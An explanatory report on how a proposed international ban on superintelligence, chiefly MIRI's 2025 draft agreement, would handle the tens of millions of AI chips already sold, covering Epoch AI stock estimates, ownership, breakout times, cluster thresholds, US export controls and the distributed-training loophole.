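# What a Ban on Superintelligence Would Do with the AI Chips That Already Exist

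## Why existing chips are a problem for a ban

A ban on superintelligence would forbid building an AI system substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. No such ban is in force, but researchers have drafted several, and most of the drafts work by controlling the specialized computer chips used to develop AI. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It contains fifteen articles of treaty text with a commentary on each.

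Manufacturers have already sold tens of millions of AI chips. Buyers would still have the working ones after an order to stop production, so the states behind the ban would have to decide what to do with them.

### Training, inference and FLOP

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do the arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual yardstick. It costs around $30,000 and needs the power supply and cooling of a data center, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chips of this class do AI work tens to thousands of times faster than ordinary computer processors.

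An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to an input. Training sets the weights, and inference is the use of the finished model, as when ChatGPT answers a question. Training takes far more hardware. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, says that training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips and running it takes only a few. Inspectors trying to prevent training can therefore concentrate on large installations, but to prevent the use of a finished model they would have to look almost everywhere.

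The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP. The sum is simple:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × fraction of the peak achieved × seconds

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and roughly twice as many on 8-bit numbers. At half their peak 8-bit speed, sixteen H100s perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week.

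### Why the drafts control hardware

Ideally, a ban would limit what AI systems can do, as Scher and colleagues would prefer. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting the amount of computation instead. Controlling the models themselves is even harder, because a model is a file, and the largest openly published ones take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of a model's weights an unsolved problem. A developer could erase every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival state.

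Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, and few people can afford to own many of them. They also come from very few firms. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines this work requires, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has the beginnings of its own supply chain, but they still think monitoring production is feasible.

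All of this helps control new chips but does little about those that already exist. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) treat these as separate problems. They judge new production manageable because governments could, in the worst case, shut the handful of factories involved. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, since a small site looks like any other commercial building. Barnett likewise considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold, some of which smugglers have moved without leaving records. But if controls on new chips hold, Koopmanschap and Barten argue, inspectors have to find the hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts, because no new ones replenish the stock.

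Governments also cannot count on controlling existing chips remotely. Future chips might have built-in hardware that reports their location or disables them without a license, but current chips lack tracking firmware, and an owner can decline to install an update that adds it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals generally depend on technical mechanisms that do not yet meet the standard a treaty would need. To control the chips that already exist, governments would have to know where they are and send people there.

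### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, sets up a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries form an Executive Council, which can admit others, and each member holds a veto. A Coalition Technical Body under the council coordinates inspections, tracks chips and proposes changes to the technical limits. Its Director-General can tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

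The draft sets two thresholds for training new models. Runs below 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, need no permission. Above it, a developer must submit its code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold, the draft forbids training unless the technical body grants an exemption for a use such as medicine or self-driving cars. Developers may use at most 10^23 FLOP to further train models that predate the agreement. These limits are strict even by the standards of 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that some thirty models had already been trained with more than 10^25.

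The draft's central rule for existing chips applies to any "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state has 120 days to find all such clusters on its territory and bring them into declared facilities open to inspectors. Owners keep their property and may go on running existing models. If inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off.

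Scher and colleagues considered destroying the existing chips but chose to keep them, because they think monitoring can work and the extra safety was not clearly worth losing every service that runs on the chips. Their judgment relies on the assumption that running the models of August 2025 would not do much to advance AI research. That assumption is weaker now. A year later, Barnett described companies racing to automate AI research, and a model able to do that work would make even a cluster of a few chips worth inspecting.

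*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online in September 2025, was a forerunner of the draft. It has the same training thresholds and 16-chip limit but gives authority to a fifteen-member council and a new international agency. Other proposals are less strict. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only MIRI's draft requires owners to consolidate their chips in monitored facilities. Four of the eight set a ceiling on training, ranging from MIRI's 10^24 FLOP to 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher.

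### A halt or a permanent prohibition

A "ban" can mean either a halt until superintelligence can be built safely or a prohibition with no planned end. MIRI's draft is the first kind, although its text gives the agreement unlimited duration. Scher and colleagues describe a postponement, potentially for decades, and suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including years of success in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and a development project under global monitoring.

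Most other detailed drafts are also conditional. In the conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues present the agreement as a way to carry out a public statement from late 2025, whose signatories want a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation, delays superintelligence until 2040. In its "Plan A", as Gan (2026) summarizes it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040.

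A permanent prohibition needs the stronger premise that nobody will ever be able to control such a system. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* asserts this, based on a 2022 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book rejects permanence, though its view of the danger is as grim as any. Its page *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* answers no, arguing that researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI, or some rogue group would evade the inspectors. The page adds that such a regime shouldn't last forever anyway, and proposes using the time to make human researchers more intelligent through biotechnology.

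A government that plans to restart development has a reason to keep its chips that a government giving up development for good does not. But AI chips typically serve for only a few years, so today's stock could help with a restart after five years but would be of little use after thirty. If a halt lasts decades, the main benefit of keeping the present chips is the work they do in the meantime. Permanence matters more for monitoring, because inspectors who must prevent misuse can tolerate a slow decline in their methods over ten years but not indefinitely.

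### What governments could do with the stock

The mildest measure is to register the chips, so that officials know who owns them and where they are. Governments can also gather the chips in inspected facilities, restrict them to approved work, or switch them off and check that they stay off. They can buy the chips from their owners, destroy them, or let them wear out and limit their replacement.

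These measures are easy to combine, and MIRI's draft uses nearly all of them. States must update their registers every 90 days. An appendix suggests that governments buy chips from small owners, or offer cheap electricity to those who move their hardware to a monitored site. A broken chip counts as working until officials certify that it has been destroyed, because someone might repair it. A state that leaves the agreement must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over its covered clusters or permanently disable them.

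### Breakout time

The security of each of these options depends on how quickly a party that breaks the ban could put the surviving chips to forbidden use. Breakout time is the time between a party deciding to break the ban and finishing the forbidden system. Other states have to notice the attempt, agree on a response and carry it out within that time.

The arithmetic of training gives a first idea of the scale. Scher and colleagues calculated how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the two thresholds, assuming 8-bit precision and half of peak speed:

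| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |

The last column shows the time needed to break the rule, which is much shorter than the time needed to build a superintelligence. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take, but some existing models were trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. If the dangerous level were 10^27 FLOP, the largest cluster in the table would need about four months to reach it at the same speed. A defector would also need time to prepare the data and software, and failed attempts would take more time.

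Without chips, the defector would first have to build an industry to make them. Scher and colleagues think that might take a decade or more if the existing chips and the factories were both gone. They concede that critics may find the breakout time under their own draft too short. To compensate, they rely on strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules.

Breakout time can also shrink while everyone complies. Gan models a leading country that has paused and a follower six months behind that secretly continues. At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. If computing capacity doubles every six months during the pause, then after two years the follower needs only 5.7 months, although the gap in ability has not changed. The inputs are illustrative, and catching up with a paused rival is easier than building superintelligence.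 But growth in computing capacity shortens breakout time more generally, which explains why MIRI's draft lets the Executive Council cap annual chip production even when every new chip goes to a monitored site.

### Whether new chips make the old ones irrelevant

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's computing power. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s crosses the Strict Threshold in under three hours, whether it represents a hundredth of the world's capacity or a ten-thousandth. If they are right, a ban can't focus on the factories and ignore the old stock, even though production has grown so fast that new chips might soon supply most of the world's computing power.

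Their reply is right for a halt but weaker for an agreement that lets supervised projects advance. Plan A allows several years of such progress before its pause. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the plan's reasoning that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the supervised ones. A small share of the world's chips does leave a covert project behind while the others advance, but once they stop, it needs only enough chips and time because it no longer has to outpace anyone.

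The amount of hardware needed for superintelligence may also fall. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a task that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 400 after five years. MIRI's draft restricts research into better algorithms largely for this reason. If some of that research continued despite the restrictions, each existing chip missing from the registers would become more dangerous over time.

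The better argument for worrying less about existing chips is that the untracked ones may be widely scattered. The same forum post estimates that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers that states could readily declare. One percent of twenty million chips would still be 200,000, but a defector would have to collect them in one place or link many small sites before training a large model on them. Barnett warns that research on training across distant sites is making the second option easier. Some of the missing chips may also already be in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately concealed facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, the range Barnett gives for training a leading model.

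## How many AI chips exist and who holds them

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing capacity of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the hardware and money going into AI, and it produces most public figures on the world's AI chips. Its January 2026 announcement, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, gave a total of more than 15 million H100 equivalents, using Nvidia revenue data that ended in October 2025. Sales have kept growing since, and a simple projection, shown below, puts the total above 50 million by the end of 2026.

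These totals measure computing capacity. To convert a chip into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. MIRI's draft uses 16-bit numbers, but this seldom changes the result because most chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

An inspector, however, has to count individual chips, which vary widely in computing power. In Epoch AI's sales table, one H100 equals about three of Nvidia's older A100s or five of Google's small TPU v5e chips. Google's newer TPUv7 equals 2.3 H100s. MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents therefore equals about 50 A100s, 80 TPU v5e chips or 7 TPUv7s.

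### How Epoch AI builds the estimate

Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue. Its *Methodology* describes the steps for Nvidia, the largest seller. Epoch AI takes the revenue from AI computing hardware that Nvidia reports each quarter, divides it among chip models using executives' remarks to investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated price. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, this revenue was $102.3 billion. If all of it had come from H100s and H200s at about $28,000 each, Nvidia would have sold about 3.7 million chips.

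Nvidia has disclosed one count that can be used to check Epoch AI's model. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Its total of 6.84 million is close to Nvidia's 7 million, but it undercounts the more powerful Blackwell chips, so it may understate total computing capacity.

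The evidence for other manufacturers is more limited. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom and divides by an estimated price per chip. Epoch AI is least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips, which rely on one company disclosure, the size of known data centers and some analysts' figures. Its figures for China's Huawei combine outside analysts' estimates.

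Epoch AI enters each uncertain quantity as a range where it can, then runs a simulation that draws many combinations from those ranges. It reports the middle result with a 90 percent interval. In its *AI Chip Sales*, most of these intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. A government planning a ban should therefore assume that the "20 million" figure could be off by perhaps a few million in either direction.

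### What the total leaves out

Epoch AI counts the main data-center chips of the largest designers. It excludes several smaller manufacturers, as well as Nvidia's self-driving-car chips and gaming cards, although some AI developers use gaming cards. It also excludes chips that Nvidia and others have not yet sold, which a government could seize or freeze before they leave the factory. Epoch does not subtract chips that owners have retired, which inflates the count, but only slightly so far because most of the stock is less than two years old.

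Smuggling causes a different error, because the ownership figures assign smuggled chips to the wrong holder. The total should already include these chips, since it comes from the vendors' revenue.

The largest uncertainty is how many of the chips are running. Vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server maker, and the final owner then has to install the hardware. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, or 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took only weeks.

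Some critics believe the delay is far longer. Zitron (2026), in *Where're All The AI Chips?*, argues that buyers take years to install Nvidia's chips and that most of the recent ones are in storage. The main evidence is an investigation with The Guardian, which found that Microsoft had about 2.2 million chips, and a Bloomberg report that only 2 of the company's 12 gigawatts of data-center capacity were for AI chips. Zitron could not establish whether the 2.2 million included chips set aside for OpenAI.

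This is good evidence that Microsoft's announcements made its AI capacity look larger than it was, but it does not show that most of the world's chips are idle. The central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) imply that five American developers were using about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If most of the 20 million had been in storage, fewer than 4 million would have been left for everyone else.

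An idle chip matters as much to a ban as a running one, and it may be harder to find because chips in crates draw no power, give off no heat and fit in a truck. If Zitron is even partly right, inspectors would have to search warehouses as well as data centers.

### Five companies own most of the stock

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The industry calls these companies hyperscalers, after the size of their data centers. The table combines this figure with estimates for individual holders from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and the May newsletter. The third and last rows show what remains after subtraction.

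| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11% |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle | 7 million | 35% |
| Chinese companies | 1 million | just over 5% |
| Everyone else | nearly 5 million | 24% |

Executives at five companies, all in one country, could therefore account for most of the stock. Few arms-control agreements have had such a convenient starting point. But much of this concentration comes from chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. TPUs make up almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents.

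Nvidia's chips are more widely spread than Google's. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data, Nvidia said that its top five buyers accounted for slightly over half of its data-center revenue in the quarter ending January 2026, and that its other customers were leading the growth. Google's chips may begin to spread too, since Anthropic plans to buy TPUs outright.

### The "Other" owners

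Epoch AI uses a category called "Other" for buyers that aren't hyperscalers, Chinese companies or one of a few large firms it can identify. Most of their chips come from Nvidia. xAI, the developer now owned by SpaceX, accounts for roughly half a million of the nearly 5 million H100-equivalents in the table's last row, and CoreWeave accounts for an unspecified number. The rest belong to smaller cloud companies and businesses that run their own hardware, such as Tesla. Apple has reportedly bought racks of Nvidia's latest chips.

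Epoch AI has no complete breakdown of this group, so it is hard to know how much work a ban would involve. Four million H100-equivalents could be in 40 sites of 100,000 each, which inspectors could visit in a month, or in 250,000 clusters of 16, the limit in MIRI's draft. The real distribution is somewhere between these extremes, and probably closer to the first, because companies usually buy such expensive chips to run in data centers.

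Nvidia's sales records would only partly show who owns its chips, because the first buyer is often a server maker or distributor rather than the final owner. The final owner can also be hard to define. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a technology company may share ownership of a data center with its builder or with outside investors, or may have pledged the chips as collateral for a loan. Epoch AI informally assigns such chips to whichever company controls them. That is adequate for research, but a government that wants to confiscate or buy the chips would also have to deal with the lenders and co-owners.

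### The leading developers mostly rent

OpenAI and Anthropic are almost absent from the ownership figures because they own very few of the chips they use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic was using about 1.2 million, mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's estimates for the other three large American developers are 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for xAI.

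An order to surrender chips would thus have to go to the cloud companies, even if the ban were aimed at the developers. This could make enforcement easier, because a cloud company knows which customer is using which machines and can cut off access without moving any chips. But the user of a data center can change quickly. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A register that listed only owners would not have shown that the use of one of the world's largest clusters had passed from one leading developer to another.

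By the same figures, the five developers together used well under half of the capacity running at the end of 2025. The rest powers the systems that choose posts and advertisements on Instagram, the AI features in Google's search engine, smaller companies' models, and scientific work in fields such as biology. A ban that switched off every chip would also stop these uses.

That share may shrink, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding capacity faster than the rest of the industry. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's capacity and quadruple their own capacity each year while the world total triples. They would hold about 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five.

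### Where the chips are

American companies also build data centers abroad, so knowing who owns a chip is not enough to know where it is. Epoch AI estimates location from customs records and data on domestic production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), used a list of known large installations and put the shares at about 75 and 15 percent. Epoch AI staff contributed to both estimates, but the methods have little in common, so the agreement on the American share is reassuring.

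The Chinese share is less certain. In the ownership data, Chinese companies hold just over 5 percent, half the figure from the customs records. Smuggled chips probably explain much of the difference. The ownership data omit them, and Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Neither figure includes the capacity that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

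China's domestic chips would be harder to count because no American company has sales records for them. Other governments would depend on China's declarations and on inspections. In the year to April 2026, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least on paper specifications. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

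At the end of 2025, about 18 percent of the world's AI chip capacity, or roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents, was outside the United States and China. That was about twice as much as in China. An agreement between the two countries would therefore cover about four-fifths of capacity by location, and they would have to persuade or pressure other countries to deal with the rest. The United States would have some leverage because American companies own some of the chips in those countries.

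### What a year's delay would add

The computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about sixfold in 2023, during the rush that followed the release of ChatGPT. Epoch sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

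This rate allows a rough projection. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were new that year. Multiplying annual sales by 2.5 gives the following totals, in which the figures for 2026 and 2027 are extrapolations and not Epoch AI's estimates:

| Year | Sold during the year | Total sold by year's end | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
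| 2025 | 13 million | 20 million | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | 33 million | 53 million | extrapolation |
| 2027 | 83 million | 137 million | extrapolation |

Recent TPU shipments fit the projection for 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100s. At the projected pace, all manufacturers would have sold about 9 million H100-equivalents that quarter. TPUs would make up 22 percent of those sales, close to their share of the stock at the end of 2025.

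If a ban began at the end of 2027 instead of 2026, there would be about 83 million more H100-equivalents, four times as many as manufacturers had sold in all the years up to 2025. That estimate could easily be too high. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that chip production now limits the growth of computing capacity, because new factories take years to build. But even if sales stayed at the projected 2026 level, the year's delay would add 33 million.

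Most of the extra chips would probably go to large data centers and have recent purchase records, which would make them easier to control. But mistakes would grow with the stock. If inspectors missed 1 percent of the chips, they would miss about 530,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 1.4 million a year later.

Counting H100-equivalents also understates how quickly the world's capacity to run finished models is growing, because that capacity depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as on arithmetic speed. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A treaty that measured chips only by arithmetic speed would miss much of that growth.

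### From chips to training capacity

At half its peak 8-bit speed, an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations per second. The capacity of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is then:

20,000,000 × 10^15 = 2 × 10^22 FLOP per second

At that speed, the stock would pass MIRI's Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP in half a second and its Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 50 seconds. Training xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take seven hours.

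No real training run could use the whole stock. Training proceeds in steps, and the chips must combine their results from each step before starting the next. This requires very fast connections, which exist inside a data center but not between thousands of sites around the world. xAI plans to expand Colossus 2, the largest AI data center, to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, but even that would be less than 3 percent of the projected stock at the end of 2026. Adding chips also stops helping beyond a certain point, because developers can divide each step into only so many useful pieces.

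Chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Huawei need different software, and a training run that combined them would be limited by the speed of the slowest. Most chips are also in use for other work. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its capacity for research and training and the rest to serve its users.

A defector, however, needs only a tiny part of the stock. If inspectors found 99.9 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents, the 20,000 they missed could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. That is slightly more than training Grok 4 required, though someone would have to connect the chips well enough to train a single model.

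## Which processors a ban would cover

Officials need to define AI chips before they can count the existing ones, but no physical property cleanly separates them from other processors. A gaming computer's graphics card does the same kind of arithmetic as an H100, but more slowly. Governments can set a limit for each chip, for the total capacity of a group of chips, or for what people do with them.

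A per-chip limit works well at a factory or customs post, where officials see one product at a time, but less well for chips already installed, because many weak chips can do the work of a few strong ones. A limit on groups of chips addresses that problem, but someone has to decide which chips belong together. Rules about use come closest to the purpose of a ban, since they can permit weather forecasting and forbid a training run on identical hardware. But officials can enforce these rules only if they know where the chips are, so a ban that regulates use still needs a hardware limit so that owners know which chips to declare.

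### Export controls as a precedent

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips since 2022. Its rules now rely on a score called Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of bits in each number being multiplied. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 990 × 16 = 15,840.

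The rules combine TPP with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives these limits:

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
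| Milder | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Milder | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Without the density test, a manufacturer could divide one fast chip into several slower ones, each scoring below 4,800. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, scores 4,992 and is just inside the stricter class. Its predecessor, the V100, scores 2,000 with a density of about 2.5, which puts it outside both classes.

Chips that score below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centers. Gaming cards above that score fall under the rules but can qualify for a license exception.

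Manufacturers design products to fit such limits. The first version of the rules also restricted the speed of the connections between chips, so Nvidia made the H800, an H100 with slower connections, for Chinese customers. The United States banned exports of the H800 too in October 2023, but DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on H800s in 2024.

Later rules are based on more than arithmetic speed. Under a January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), officials review exports of a chip to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if its performance score is below 21,000 and its memory transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 meets both conditions, and its faster B200 meets neither.

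In November 2026 the bureau added a limit for whole data centers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. That is about 758 H100s. The rule adds together "linked data centers" that share resources and balance their workloads. After a sale, a transfer or a change of use can require a new license. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

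American law already contains a capacity limit for groups of chips and a test for which sites form a group. MIRI's draft has the same two elements, but its limit is 47 times lower and applies to every owner.

### The definitions in MIRI's draft

American law would be less help in defining superintelligence itself. The government now uses "super intelligence" for ordinary AI, as in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). MIRI's draft defines artificial superintelligence as any AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that, so under the draft the parties would presume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence.

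Which processors the ban would cover therefore depends mostly on how the draft defines hardware. The widest category, "advanced computer chips", includes all chips made with 28-nanometer technology, introduced around 2011, or anything finer. It covers the main processors in modern phones and laptops, but the only sales of these that the draft restricts are those to countries outside the agreement.

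AI chips are a subset of these. The draft defines them as circuits designed primarily for AI, plus other hardware that could be effectively repurposed for it, and leaves a more precise definition to an annex. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, so the obligation to declare hardware depends mainly on its total capacity.

A covered chip cluster has more than 16 H100-equivalents, or 253,440 TPP. Chips count as one cluster if any of these conditions holds:

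- They are in the same place.
- The connections between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second.
- Their owner has networked them to perform workloads together.

Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centers are slower than that. Their examples of covered clusters include Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single cabinet with 72 chips, and all supercomputers, which would include those used only for weather forecasting. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would also be covered, but two would not, because they have exactly 16 chips and the limit applies only above 16.

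Defining the covered chips by computing capacity has practical advantages over listing products by name. A list would go out of date with each new generation of chips, and a manufacturer could evade it by selling a slightly different chip under another name. A limit on operations per second also follows from the limits on training, because it determines how long an illegal training run would take on undeclared hardware. Scher and colleagues considered memory and other properties but judged them less important than speed.

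Inspectors at the factory can still use names and designs to identify AI chips. Current AI chips have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices, which make them easy to tell from phone chips made with the same process.

### Why the limit is 16

Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach the Monitored Threshold and two years to reach the Strict Threshold, so someone with that many undeclared chips could reach the lower threshold, but reaching the higher one would be impractical. These times assume training with 8-bit numbers and would double with 16-bit numbers.

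The limit also had to exempt ordinary people, and very few individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips. Owners of smaller groups of chips could keep them where they are, provided they don't combine them, train forbidden models on them or rotate them among sites to evade monitoring. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales above one H100-equivalent, in case someone assembles a new cluster from loose chips.

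A lower limit would cover many more sites that are hard to find. Scher and colleagues expect the search to become quite difficult below about 100 chips, so a limit of 16 already covers clusters too small for inspectors to detect reliably. The limit could still be partly enforced for those clusters, because a technician who knew of an undeclared cluster of 50 chips could report it as a violation.

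The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is not a precise safety boundary. The draft mentions 8 as a possible replacement. A footnote to *Article II* of the forerunner treaty says that that treaty's limit, also 16, is twice the one Yudkowsky and Soares's book described as clearly safe.

### The memory limit and older chips

This definition is weakest on distributed training, in which many separate sites train one model over the internet. The draft already forbids this, since it counts chips networked for a common task as one cluster wherever they are, but each site could be small enough to look lawful on its own. The drafters expected slow connections to make such training impractical, and that assumption has weakened. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research in which large-scale training needed a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. It also cites a warning by Ramiah and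 colleagues that limits on networking are an increasingly questionable safeguard.

Robi Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, reviewed the published experiments and built a simulator to estimate how well distributed training would work at larger scales. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concludes that the original definition left a real loophole. Rahman proposes also covering any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in sixteen H100s. This change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model this way and require five times as many sites.

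The two limits affect different chips. The table shows how many chips of one type in one place would form a covered cluster under each limit. The memory sizes of the H100, H200 and B200 come from *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a database from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. The RTX 5090's memory size comes from Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026), and the other specifications come from Nvidia. The TPP scores use each chip's highest rating, as the American rules do.

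| Chip | Memory | TPP | Chips needed, by TPP | Chips needed, by memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 32 GB | 2,000 | 127 | 41 |
| A100 | 80 GB | 4,992 | 51 | 17 |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 24 GB | 5,285 | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 5090 (gaming) | 32 GB | 6,704 | 38 | 41 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 15,840 | 17 | 17 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 15,840 | 17 | 10 |
| B200 | 180 GB | 36,000 | 8 | 8 |

Passing either limit is enough, so the smaller number applies. The memory limit makes no difference for the H100 and B200, but it cuts the number of V100s or A100s an owner can keep by about two-thirds. Nvidia also sold versions of the V100 and A100 with half as much memory, and the numbers for those are 81 and 33, respectively. Older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a limit on speed alone lets an owner keep many of them.

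Closing the loophole would require governments to inspect much weaker clusters. Forty-one V100s are only about as fast as five H100s. Running on their own at half their peak speed, they would need about 45 days to reach the Monitored Threshold and 12 years to reach the Strict one. Many of the newly covered owners would be universities and small companies with a few old servers. Three eight-chip A100 servers would exceed the memory limit with less than half the computing power that the original draft allowed.

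Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well distributed training works, and Rahman's estimates extrapolate to scales that nobody has attempted. The memory limit is also only one safeguard. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a conference paper on the same research, also recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing and forensic accounting. A secret operation would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians to maintain them, and Rahman considers it highly unlikely that a government could hide all this.

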